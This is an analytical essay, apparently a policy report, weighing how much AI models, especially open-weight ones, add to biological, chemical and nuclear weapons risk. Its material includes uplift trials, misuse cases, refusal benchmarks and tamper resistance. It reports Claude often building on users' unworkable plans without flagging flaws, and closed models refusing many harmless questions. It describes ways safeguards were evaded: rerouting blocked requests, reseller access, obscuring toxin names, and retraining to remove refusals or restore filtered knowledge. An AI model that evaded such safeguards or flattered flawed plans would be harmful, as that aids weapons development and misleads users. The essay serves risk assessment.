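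People with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. The model working alone made 4.0. Even the best protocols had two critical errors. The Mythos group scored significantly higher overall than the web-only group, but the size of the gain is unclear. One reading of Anthropic's chart gives the Mythos group 0.64 of the available points and the web-only group 0.37. *Section 2*, a summary, puts the web-only group at 0.27, perhaps because Anthropic also included the control group from an older trial.

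Results from such small groups are an unreliable guide to progress. In that older trial, people with Claude Opus 4.5 made 5.6 critical errors on average, fewer than those who used the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group also had an extra day, so the trials weren't strictly comparable.

The chance of an error-free protocol rises steeply as the average number of fatal errors falls. If each of the 18 errors were equally likely and independent of the others, someone who averages 6.6 errors would avoid all of them about once in 3,700 attempts, and someone who averages 4.3 about once in 140. At an average of 1.8, below which Anthropic would consider the result notable, the chance would be about one in seven. Real errors aren't independent, so these odds are rough, but steady improvement could make almost no practical difference for several generations and then a large difference in the next. Someone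 with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic says is difficult for experts in this case.

In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. The trial had no comparison group working without AI. Expert graders judged none of the plans to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The model often built on a user's unworkable idea without pointing out the problem.

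People who knew more got better results. Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to work with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it 3, meaning its help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it 4. Most of the specialists reached a plan that they thought had only narrow gaps. Several found the model most useful in the areas they knew least about, although one warned that people are also least likely to notice its mistakes there.

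Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. This baseline is reasonable for tracking AI's progress, but it overstates the marginal risk of a new model, because an attacker in 2026 could also use many other models released since 2023.

### Where Anthropic draws the line

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable attackers, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, to make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

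Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1 and has judged them to be below CB-2, but it has become less sure about CB-2. In June 2026, it called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if they had it without safeguards. It placed Claude Opus 5 between the two thresholds in July, and Mythos 5.1 in September. It has since released Claude Mythos 5.2.

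Anthropic treats a model as CB-1 partly as a precaution. For Mythos Preview, it said it was hard to be confident whether any model had passed that threshold. CB-1 concerns people with roughly an undergraduate's training, but Anthropic's human trials for Mythos Preview used people with doctorates. The one large laboratory trial with undergraduates found no significant gain, although it tested older models. The precaution may well be justified, but it doesn't show that a science graduate with Claude could build a biological weapon.

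Outside reviewers have also found the evidence thin. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, but notes that the judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human competitors in an automated RNA-design test had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic gave the model, so the result may understate what the model can do. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its biological and chemical findings, although it had given outsiders access to a similar version of the model to study other risks.

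### What people have tried to do with Claude

Evidence of actual misuse is much scarcer than trial results. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons:

- A platform that gave virologists covert access to AI models tried to get help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade immunity, and a military institute would have carried it out. Claude's filters blocked the requests, and the platform's developers arranged to send such requests to a competitor's more permissive model.
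- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, over several weeks, about how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters kept this work to two of its weakest models.
- A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
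- A researcher catalogued venom molecules and built a system to improve them. The declared purpose was to find new painkillers and other medicines, but some of the molecules could cause paralysis.
- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme, and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic says the people involved were working scientists and doesn't claim they intended harm. Much of this research could also lead to medicines or help doctors recognise a dangerous natural virus. In the avian influenza case, the company judged that Claude gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design, because the models were too weak for expert biology.

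Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, was much more alarmed. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he calls the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Anthropic is more cautious and takes the cases as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern routinely get around its controls, not that Claude has made an attack imminent. In 30 days of activity associated with such states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

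The published details fit Anthropic's interpretation better. A grant application is a long way from a weapon, and people in countries where Claude isn't available have to hide their location to use it, even if their work is harmless. But Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check whether Weber has good reasons for his stronger claim.

None of the five cases involved an amateur working alone. They suggest that AI can save trained scientists time, at least on paperwork and analysis, but they are weak evidence about whether AI would let someone build a weapon they otherwise couldn't. They are also weak evidence of how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases it found and can only find misuse of its own models.

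### The trial that would settle it

No public laboratory trial appears to have tested beginners with models from 2026, and none appears to have tested trained biologists with any model. The best laboratory evidence therefore does not cover the models governments are now debating or the people who could probably do the most with them. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill.

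A better trial would give current models, with their safeguards removed, to beginners, recent biology graduates, and biologists with doctorates in fields other than virology. Others with the same training would have only the web. Everyone would work with a harmless virus and do the whole job, including choosing and ordering materials, setting up equipment and recovering from failed experiments.

It would also have to be much larger. If 6.6% of beginners succeed with the web alone, researchers would need about 320 beginners with AI and 320 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than four times the size of Hong and colleagues' trial. Detecting a fivefold increase would take only about 35 people in each group.

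The trial might find different effects in different groups. If AI greatly helped people with doctorates but did little for beginners, the main worry would be the laboratory biologists in Righetti's example, not his far larger group of science graduates. A fivefold increase among beginners would be decisive evidence that AI helps with physical work, which sceptics doubt most. If the trial ruled out even a doubling in all three groups, it would be very hard to argue that the help those models give with known biological weapons made them too dangerous to publish.

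## Why nuclear and chemical weapons are different

The case for withholding a model's weights is strongest for biological weapons, because someone with little money might start an epidemic that would then spread on its own. A nuclear weapon needs a material that hardly anyone can make, and a chemical weapon harms only the people its poison reaches. A model could therefore add very different amounts of risk for each type of weapon, even if it contained as much information about one as about the others. Companies and lawmakers still often put all three in one category.

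### Designing a bomb and making one

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a bomb without using any secrets. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, because US officials worried about which country would get the bomb next and called it the "Nth country". A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. They worked from published literature and used a computer for calculations. They and the committee overseeing them could communicate only in writing, in case a facial expression gave something away.

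The physicists finished the design in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. Nobody built the bomb, and its only test was hypothetical. A State Department notice called the design "workable", according to records published by the National Security Archive (2025). One of the physicists, David Dobson, later recalled that a senior Livermore scientist told them the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

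The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment*, is more doubtful and thinks the experiment should not be cited as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. Government censors removed most of the technical findings, and what remains of Livermore's own review suggests that the physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. Livermore also placed the physicists in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, so they were not typical.

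Even if the design would have worked, a country would still have needed fissile material, the specially prepared uranium or plutonium that a nuclear explosion requires. Livermore's report called plutonium production the major expense. It estimated that the plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. Those sums are worth very roughly $600 million and $100 million today. If 300 people worked at the plants for five years, their work would total 1,500 person-years, and the three person-years spent on the design would equal 0.2% of that. An AI model that produced the same design in an afternoon would therefore save very little of the total work. It might save more of the engineering work needed to turn a design into a device, but it still couldn't supply the plutonium.

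Even if a small group could pay to make fissile material, it couldn't easily hide the work, which takes large buildings or gives off traces that other countries can detect. The group would have to steal the material instead.

Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, accept that a group might build a crude nuclear device using public information, so, like most specialists, they see access to material as the main obstacle. Their paper came out of meetings between nuclear-security experts and AI developers, who were most worried that a model might help someone steal material or sabotage a nuclear plant. Sabotage could release a great deal of radiation, though it would not cause a nuclear explosion. Plants publish many documents about their operations, and a model could read more of them than any human attacker. Some of the experts replied that older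 software can sift documents too. At the best-protected sites, an attacker would probably still have to get inside.

Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), which draws on the same meetings, concludes that strengthening security at nuclear sites may do more good than focusing on what AI models can do. The Forum represents AI companies and paid for the meetings, so this conclusion suits its members. However, the National Security Archive, which does not sell AI models, also considers fissile material the most significant barrier. If they are right, withholding a model because it can explain a lot of nuclear physics would do little to stop a small group from building a nuclear weapon. A model that is very good at breaking into computer systems is more worrying, but that is a reason to test its hacking ability, which also threatens hospitals and power grids.

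### What a government could gain

Engineering advice may be much more useful to a government than to a small group, because only the government can build the plants. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) argues that AI could help a state with enrichment (the process that makes uranium usable in a weapon), reactor modelling and getting round export controls. AI might also replace some of the experienced staff a new programme would struggle to recruit.

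Allison and Herzog describe a race between tools that help a state build weapons in secret and tools that help others catch it. They express the balance as a simple difference:

advantage to the state = its ability to hide − others' ability to detect

They set the ability to hide at 20 today and the ability to detect at 50, so the balance is −30, in favour of detection. If detection did not improve and the ability to hide doubled every year, the two would be equal in about 16 months. They expect detection to improve in jumps, usually after a crisis such as the 1991 discovery of a large Iraqi programme that inspectors had mostly missed.

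Allison and Herzog offer the invented scale as a way to organise the problem, not as a forecast. It shows that a lead in detection can disappear, but gives no evidence that AI has reduced that lead so far. They also discuss a more optimistic view from the scholar Montgomery, who argues that states will struggle to fit new technology into their nuclear programmes, as they often have before. They reply that general-purpose AI is so common that most states will already have people who can use it well.

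Specialists surveyed for *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) expected AI to give modest help with nuclear weapons. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the study, and between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions. Most thought AI could assist with design and simulation if it had good data, but the best data are classified. Established nuclear powers have already solved most of the relevant problems, so a state starting its first programme might benefit more. These are untested opinions that predate the current models.

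Open weights would particularly appeal to such a state. A government with a secret weapons programme would risk exposing it by sending questions to an American company's servers, but it could run a downloaded model on its own computers without anyone knowing. However, a government that can afford an enrichment plant can usually hire physicists, and may be able to steal a closed model or train its own. An open model would therefore probably save it time rather than enable it to build a bomb it couldn't otherwise build.

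### Why the public evidence is so thin

No public trial appears to have measured how much AI helps people with nuclear weapons work, as researchers have done with beginners in biology. The closest equivalent is a partnership between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

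After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that didn't reveal secrets. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA couldn't share classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the filter on hundreds of invented requests. It caught 94.8% of the dangerous requests, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% correctly overall.

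Those figures imply that about 73% of the test requests were dangerous, since the filter's only errors were missing 5.2% of the dangerous requests, and those misses were 3.8% of all requests. If there were 300 requests, only about 80 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would get through 80 of them without a mistake about 45% of the time, so the perfect score doesn't rule out an error rate that high. In real use, the filter flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, and Anthropic recognised the error after reviewing them together with related conversations. The filter also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

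The public cannot learn from any of this how much Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic's account gives scores for the filter but not for the model. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 has sections on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear tests.

Secrecy explains much of the gap. Testers need to know the right answers, and many of those are classified. The Frontier Model Forum says that without realistic information, companies struggle to design tests or decide what result should count as dangerous. US law also treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it, so a model's correct answer might be secret too. The government relied on this rule in 1979 when it tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. If the government announced that a public model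 had answered correctly, it would also tell everyone where to find a correct answer.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that a filter to protect nuclear secrets is pointless if Claude never had access to them. She may be right about the most sensitive design details. That would also be reassuring about open models, since nobody can extract secrets from weights that never contained them. But the Nth Country physicists had no secrets to work from either, and they produced at least a plausible design. Many of the engineering and procurement problems a state faces don't involve secrets.

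The NNSA's help is also hard to extend to open models, because a filter like Anthropic's can't protect a model once people have downloaded it. The warning signs could help a developer test a model before publishing it, but the NNSA is unlikely to share them with Moonshot or Z.AI. China has its own nuclear weapons experts, so it could test Chinese models if it wanted to.

### What Aum Shinrikyo managed

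The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is an unusually useful example because it pursued biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It had money and trained scientists but failed to make effective biological weapons. It opened its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and began with biology. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* describes how members sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks near American bases and Japan's parliament, but their methods were so crude that the toxin was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 they released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died, and local people complained about the smell. *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) describes the cult's unsuccessful attempt to build a nuclear weapon.

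The cult had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The cult wanted to kill on a huge scale and had spent about five years on its weapons, but it killed far fewer people than many terrorists have with ordinary explosives.

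Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of the cult based partly on interviews with members in prison. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he says growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while trained people can "follow the recipe" to make chemical weapons.

If chemistry depends less on tacit knowledge than biology does, as his remark suggests, good written advice should be more useful to a chemical attacker, and a model might raise his chance of success by more. But Aum's chemists got as far as they did without a model. AI would make the most difference to a group with some chemical training but no experience with weapons. The specialists in Bajema and Zarka's study reached much the same view: they thought AI could help such people plan and buy what they needed, but that producing and handling dangerous chemicals would still take practical skill.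 Only 17 to 34 specialists answered each of the main chemical questions, and there appears to be no public trial of chemical uplift to check their answers against.

People working on biological risks still cite Aum as the kind of group that AI might help, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. The same article describes University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, which used several AI tools to design explosive devices, among other purposes. This fits the view of many of the experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed that most armed groups prefer weapons they already know. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) cites predictions by several prominent Americans that terrorists would carry out a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No terrorist attack on that scale followed.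 That record is a reason to doubt that many groups are waiting only for better instructions, though almost all of it predates capable AI models.

### A poison does not reproduce

An infected person produces more of the virus and can pass it on. Suppose an attacker infects ten people and each case leads to two more. After ten rounds of infection, 20,470 people have caught the disease. To harm as many with a chemical, the attacker would have to expose about 20,000 people himself. Poison on a victim's clothes can injure a rescuer, but less of it is passed on at each step, so it soon stops spreading.

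Some biological weapons don't spread like this. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, and botulinum toxin never does. An attack with either is more like a chemical attack in this respect, and the largest estimates of deaths from biological weapons don't apply to it.

A chemical attacker who wants to kill more people generally has to make more poison, which means buying more ingredients, running more equipment and running a greater risk of an accident or police attention. Advice from a model may improve the attacker's methods, but the harm will still depend on how much poison the attacker makes.

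The difference in scale matters a great deal for open release. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open model raised the yearly chance of a chemical attack from 2% to 4%. If each attack killed 13 people, as in Tokyo, the model would cause about 0.26 extra expected deaths a year. If each killed 1,000, it would cause 20. The earlier estimate for epidemics was 600 to 15,000 extra deaths a year, assuming open models were responsible for half of the added risk. If preventing a death is worth $1 million to $10 million, preventing 20 a year would easily justify spending $5 million on testing, but it would probably not justify withholding a model that millions of people found useful.

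### What each weapon implies for open release

| Weapon | Information barrier | Material barrier | Possible scale | Detectability before an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | High, mainly because of laboratory skill | Fairly low, since a small amount can start an epidemic | Millions of deaths if it spreads | Low, because the work can resemble ordinary research |
| Chemical | Moderate for trained chemists | Moderate, and higher for a larger attack | Usually tens to thousands of deaths | Moderate, and higher for a larger attack |
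| Nuclear | Moderate for a crude design, high for a reliable one | Very high | Tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths from one weapon | High while a state makes fissile material, lower for theft or final assembly |

Lack of information and skill is a large part of what stops an attacker from making biological weapons, and the possible harm is enormous. Proof that a model gives attackers serious help would therefore be a strong reason to keep its weights private.

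The risk of chemical weapons justifies testing and reasonable safeguards before a model is released, particularly since a developer can test for chemical and biological dangers together. Withholding a model would make sense only if it enabled people with little training to make a chemical weapon on a scale that Aum never achieved.

A developer can't properly test for nuclear uplift without a government's help, so its main duty is to let cleared experts examine a highly capable model before publication. They should assess what the model would add to a state's programme, because a small group would still lack the uranium or plutonium for a weapon. Preventing a nuclear attack by such a group depends much more on the people who guard those materials than on those who publish AI models.

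## What open weights add to the risk

For biological weapons, how much risk an open release adds depends on how good open models are at biology, how far they trail closed models, and whether any safeguards the developer builds into the weights still work after release.

### What open models know about biology

Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. But Guerra gives no scores, so the gap could still be large.

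Reflection, an American developer, supplies some numbers in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which introduces its first open model, Beam. It ran 13 open models through four tests that specialists had written:

| Test | Subject | Expert biologists | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | Kimi K3, 59% |
| World-Class Biology | Research problems that need rare expertise | 14% | Kimi K3, 48% |
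| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | Virology methods and failed experiments | 21% | GLM-5.2, 56% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with organisms of weapons concern | 31% | Beam, 61% |

Even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48% on human pathogens. On a multi-step DNA-design task, 11 of the models solved all ten problems at least once in three tries. As the laboratory trial with beginners showed, a high score doesn't mean that a model can help someone complete an experiment. But lack of biological knowledge is no longer a reason to consider open models harmless.

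Open models may not be far behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, scored 56% on the text questions of the virology test, about the same as the 57% that Anthropic reported for the closed Claude Mythos Preview. The two scores may not cover the same questions, so they don't prove the models are equal.

In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra says that in biology "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". If she is right, open release has added little risk so far, partly because no model, open or closed, gives an attacker everything they need.

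### Whether they will share it

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 542 biology questions to 52 models. They thought a model should refuse 398 when an ordinary user asked, and answer the other 144. They asked each question without jailbreaks or follow-ups.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model, refused 96% of the dangerous questions. Among the open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused the most, at 47%. GLM-5.2 refused 33%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused less than 6%. However, Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76% of the harmless questions, while most models answered nearly all of them. A scientist with a legitimate question near the boundary between harmless and dangerous may well find an open model more useful.

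Someone who wants dangerous answers needs only one permissive model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 questions, and the best combination of six models answered nine more. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the test, argues in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that the strongest closed safeguards offer little practical security as long as capable, permissive open models are free to download.

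By the same reasoning, the next open release adds risk only to the extent that its answers improve on DeepSeek's. Marshall and colleagues didn't measure this, because they recorded whether a model answered, not whether its answer was right.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, also tested GLM-5.2 and found it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests on it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

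GLM-5.2 refused a third of SecureBio's questions and none of SaferAI's tasks, probably because the requests were different. Most of SecureBio's 398 questions concerned catastrophic harm, while SaferAI set biology tasks that also have legitimate uses.

Some newer open models refuse more dangerous questions. When Reflection ran SecureBio's test, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77% of the dangerous questions and Beam refused 65%. (Reflection also got 61% for gpt-oss-120b, where Marshall and colleagues had got 47%, so small differences between testers' results mean little.) The higher refusal rates are a real improvement in protection against people who ask a dangerous question on impulse, but they do much less to stop a determined attacker, who by Casper's estimate can remove the refusals for a few thousand dollars at most.

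Reflection concluded that Beam adds no material risk beyond comparable open models. It based this partly on a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education spent five hours planning how to reconstruct a pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

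Reflection took this to mean that neither model gives novices material uplift. But the trial couldn't show that, because it had no comparison group working without a model. Average scores are also a poor measure of the danger if one user in ten gets much further than the rest, since a single successful attacker could cause mass casualties.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

In worst-case testing, the developer removes a model's refusals, trains it further for the harmful task, gives it useful tools and records its best performance. When OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web.

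The altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. The altered model may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models of the time, but not enough to substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish.

This was good evidence about one model in the summer of 2025, but it is of very little use for judging the models of 2026. The comparison with o3 was reassuring only because OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold for biological risk. Marshall and colleagues note that OpenAI now rates GPT-5.5 as High in biology, and SaferAI thinks GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind it. A developer could not offer the same reassurance by showing that its new open model was no better than GPT-5.5, because OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 risky enough to need extra safeguards.

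The result for gpt-oss could also become outdated as people find better ways to train the model and connect it to better tools. OpenAI couldn't then withdraw the model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people were downloading the larger version more than three million times a month.

The review by Paskov and colleagues suggests that other developers have been slow to follow OpenAI's example. Transformer reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

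### How long a closed model stays ahead

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests of general ability. The average gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Suppose a closed model first gives serious help with a biological weapon in January 2027. If the average four-month lag held, an equally capable open model would arrive in May. Governments would have four months to prepare, minus the time it took anyone to notice that the closed model could give such help.

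An attacker might not have to wait that long. An open model that falls just short when its developer publishes it could cross the threshold after further training:

month in which an attacker has an equal = usual lag − months of progress that further training is worth

If further training is worth two months of progress (an invented figure), he has an equally capable model in March. Worst-case tests could measure the real gain from further training.

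A four-month delay could prevent 200 to 5,000 expected deaths, as long as nobody else published a similar model first. This range is based on the earlier estimate, in which open models account for half of the added risk.

Other estimates of the lag are similar or somewhat longer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, a closed model from six months earlier, and the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in hacking, depending on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

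None of these estimates is for biology, and a general index may be a poor guide to it. An open model can be far behind in one subject and almost level in another. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 42% at rewriting software in a different programming language, and Mythos Preview scored 80%. On graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview scored 93%. If helping with biology is more like answering those questions than rewriting software, the lag in biology could be much shorter than four months.

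The gap could also be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* finds that it is almost twice as long on private tests, which developers can't train for, as on public ones. That would make it nearly eight months, although private testers sometimes use open models through hosting companies that run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. Reflection's virology scores also leave out the questions with images. A model that reads well but can't tell from a photograph why an experiment failed might be far less useful in a laboratory.

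The equally capable open model in the example could therefore arrive almost immediately or as late as September. A government that planned for a four-month lag might have almost no time to prepare.

The delay may already be over for one threshold. GLM-5.2 now matches the overall ability of a closed model released seven months after Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic adopted its stronger weapons safeguards. That doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 has crossed the threshold, since Anthropic never established that Opus 4 had. But if extra safeguards were a reasonable precaution for Opus 4, it is hard to see why a more generally capable model should need none.

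### Can a safeguard survive publication?

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how much hostile retraining a safeguard withstands before it fails. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* says that safeguards are improving but that the barriers to removing them are still "frighteningly low". The essay also warns that AI agents can do more and more of the engineering needed to remove safeguards. As a result, an attacker's lack of expertise will protect the public less, and cost will be the main obstacle.

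Guerra doubts that anyone will ever build a fully tamper-resistant model. Casper and his co-authors think enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the retraining difficult. That would still be useful, because if retraining cost $200,000, for instance, few lone attackers could afford it, though a government could.

Once one person has removed a safeguard from an open model and posted the altered version, everyone else can download it for free. The safeguard therefore has to withstand the most skilled person who is willing to publish the result, and that person may have no interest in weapons.

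#### Keeping the knowledge out

Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats without making them worse at unrelated tasks.

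The models trained on filtered data were also much harder to tamper with. They still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of text related to biological threats, roughly the length of 2,000 books. Safeguards that developers add after the main training failed more than ten times sooner. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

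O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. A trained biologist who knows which papers he needs can give them to the model and ask for help. A beginner may not know which papers to look for, so filtering should hinder him more, unless the model can search well enough to find them for him.

It is also unclear whether filtering works for the largest models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models often learn more from each example, so they may need much stricter filtering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that one version of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, and that filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics. A developer may therefore have to remove much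 of ordinary virology to keep out the dangerous part, which would make its model less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers.

The evidence from specialised biological models is less encouraging. Evo 2 is an open model trained on DNA sequences instead of text, and its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Scale AI and several research partners restored the missing ability with less than an hour of further training on one chip, which costs a few dollars to rent for that long. Some of the ability was present even before this further training. Information inside the unaltered model predicted dangerous traits about as well as models trained without a filter. Living things share much of their biology, so a model can infer part of what a filter removes.

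Evo 2 still wasn't much use for building a weapon. Its predictions of how mutations affect a virus scored only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Scale AI considers far too low for reliable misuse. So the experiment shows that this filter was weak, but not that the model was dangerous without it.

#### Separating the knowledge

Amodei's statement on open weights cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on another approach, modular training, which is meant to concentrate dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model. The developer could then leave that part out of the version it publishes and keep the complete version on its own servers for vetted scientists.

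This approach would fit a proposal in *ABC-Bench* (2026) to keep some of the riskiest biological skills out of widely available models, especially open ones, while accredited researchers keep access to those skills. The approach might also waste less than filtering, because the developer wouldn't have to throw away the knowledge or train a second model.

However, modular training has the same two problems as filtering. Some of the dangerous knowledge may end up in the part the developer publishes, and outsiders may be able to teach the model the rest. Modular training is a promising idea, but no developer should rely on it to justify publishing a dangerous model until skilled people have tried and failed to restore the missing knowledge in a large model.

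### Closed models fail too

Supporters of open release reply that closed models' safeguards sometimes fail and that thieves could steal their weights. They are right that open models should be compared with closed models as attackers would actually use them, since no closed model is perfectly guarded.

Safeguards on closed models do fail. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports that frontier models missed many biological threats hidden in realistic research tasks, even though filters also blocked a lot of legitimate work. In Marshall and colleagues' tests, Google's closed Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 10% of the dangerous questions, and most of the 52 models never refused questions on one dangerous topic.

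Safeguards on closed models can also change within weeks. Between May and July 2026, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67% to 52%, so a closed model can become less safe without its users knowing why. In that time, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 46% to 74%, while it still answered almost all the harmless questions. DeepSeek could not make such an update to the copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 that people have already downloaded.

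How much risk open weights add depends on how good the safeguards on closed models are. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 20 dangerous questions, and each has a 90% chance of getting past a closed model's safeguards without alerting the developer. His chance of getting all 20 answers unnoticed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If each question has a 99% chance, his overall chance is about 82%. If he instead runs an open model on his own computer, altered to remove its safeguards, nothing blocks his questions and the developer can't see them. Open weights therefore add a great deal of risk in the first case and fairly little in the second.

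These invented figures are based on the assumptions that the questions are independent and that the developer acts on the first alert. In practice, an attacker who finds a good jailbreak may be able to reuse it, and one who buys access through a reseller can return under another name. Even so, Anthropic caught some people who had reached Claude through intermediaries.

If someone stole a closed model's weights and published them, the difference between that model and an open one would disappear, but the chance of this may be small. If it were 5% a year, a developer trying to preserve an eight-month lead would have about a 3% chance of losing it this way.

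Open weights add the most risk when a closed developer guards its model well and nobody has released the weights of an equally capable model. They add little if the closed model answers almost anything, or if a permissive open model of the same ability is already available.

### The comparison nobody has published

No public study appears to have run a worst-case biology test on the leading open models of 2026 and compared them with everything else an attacker could use. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact and says the results show only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts.

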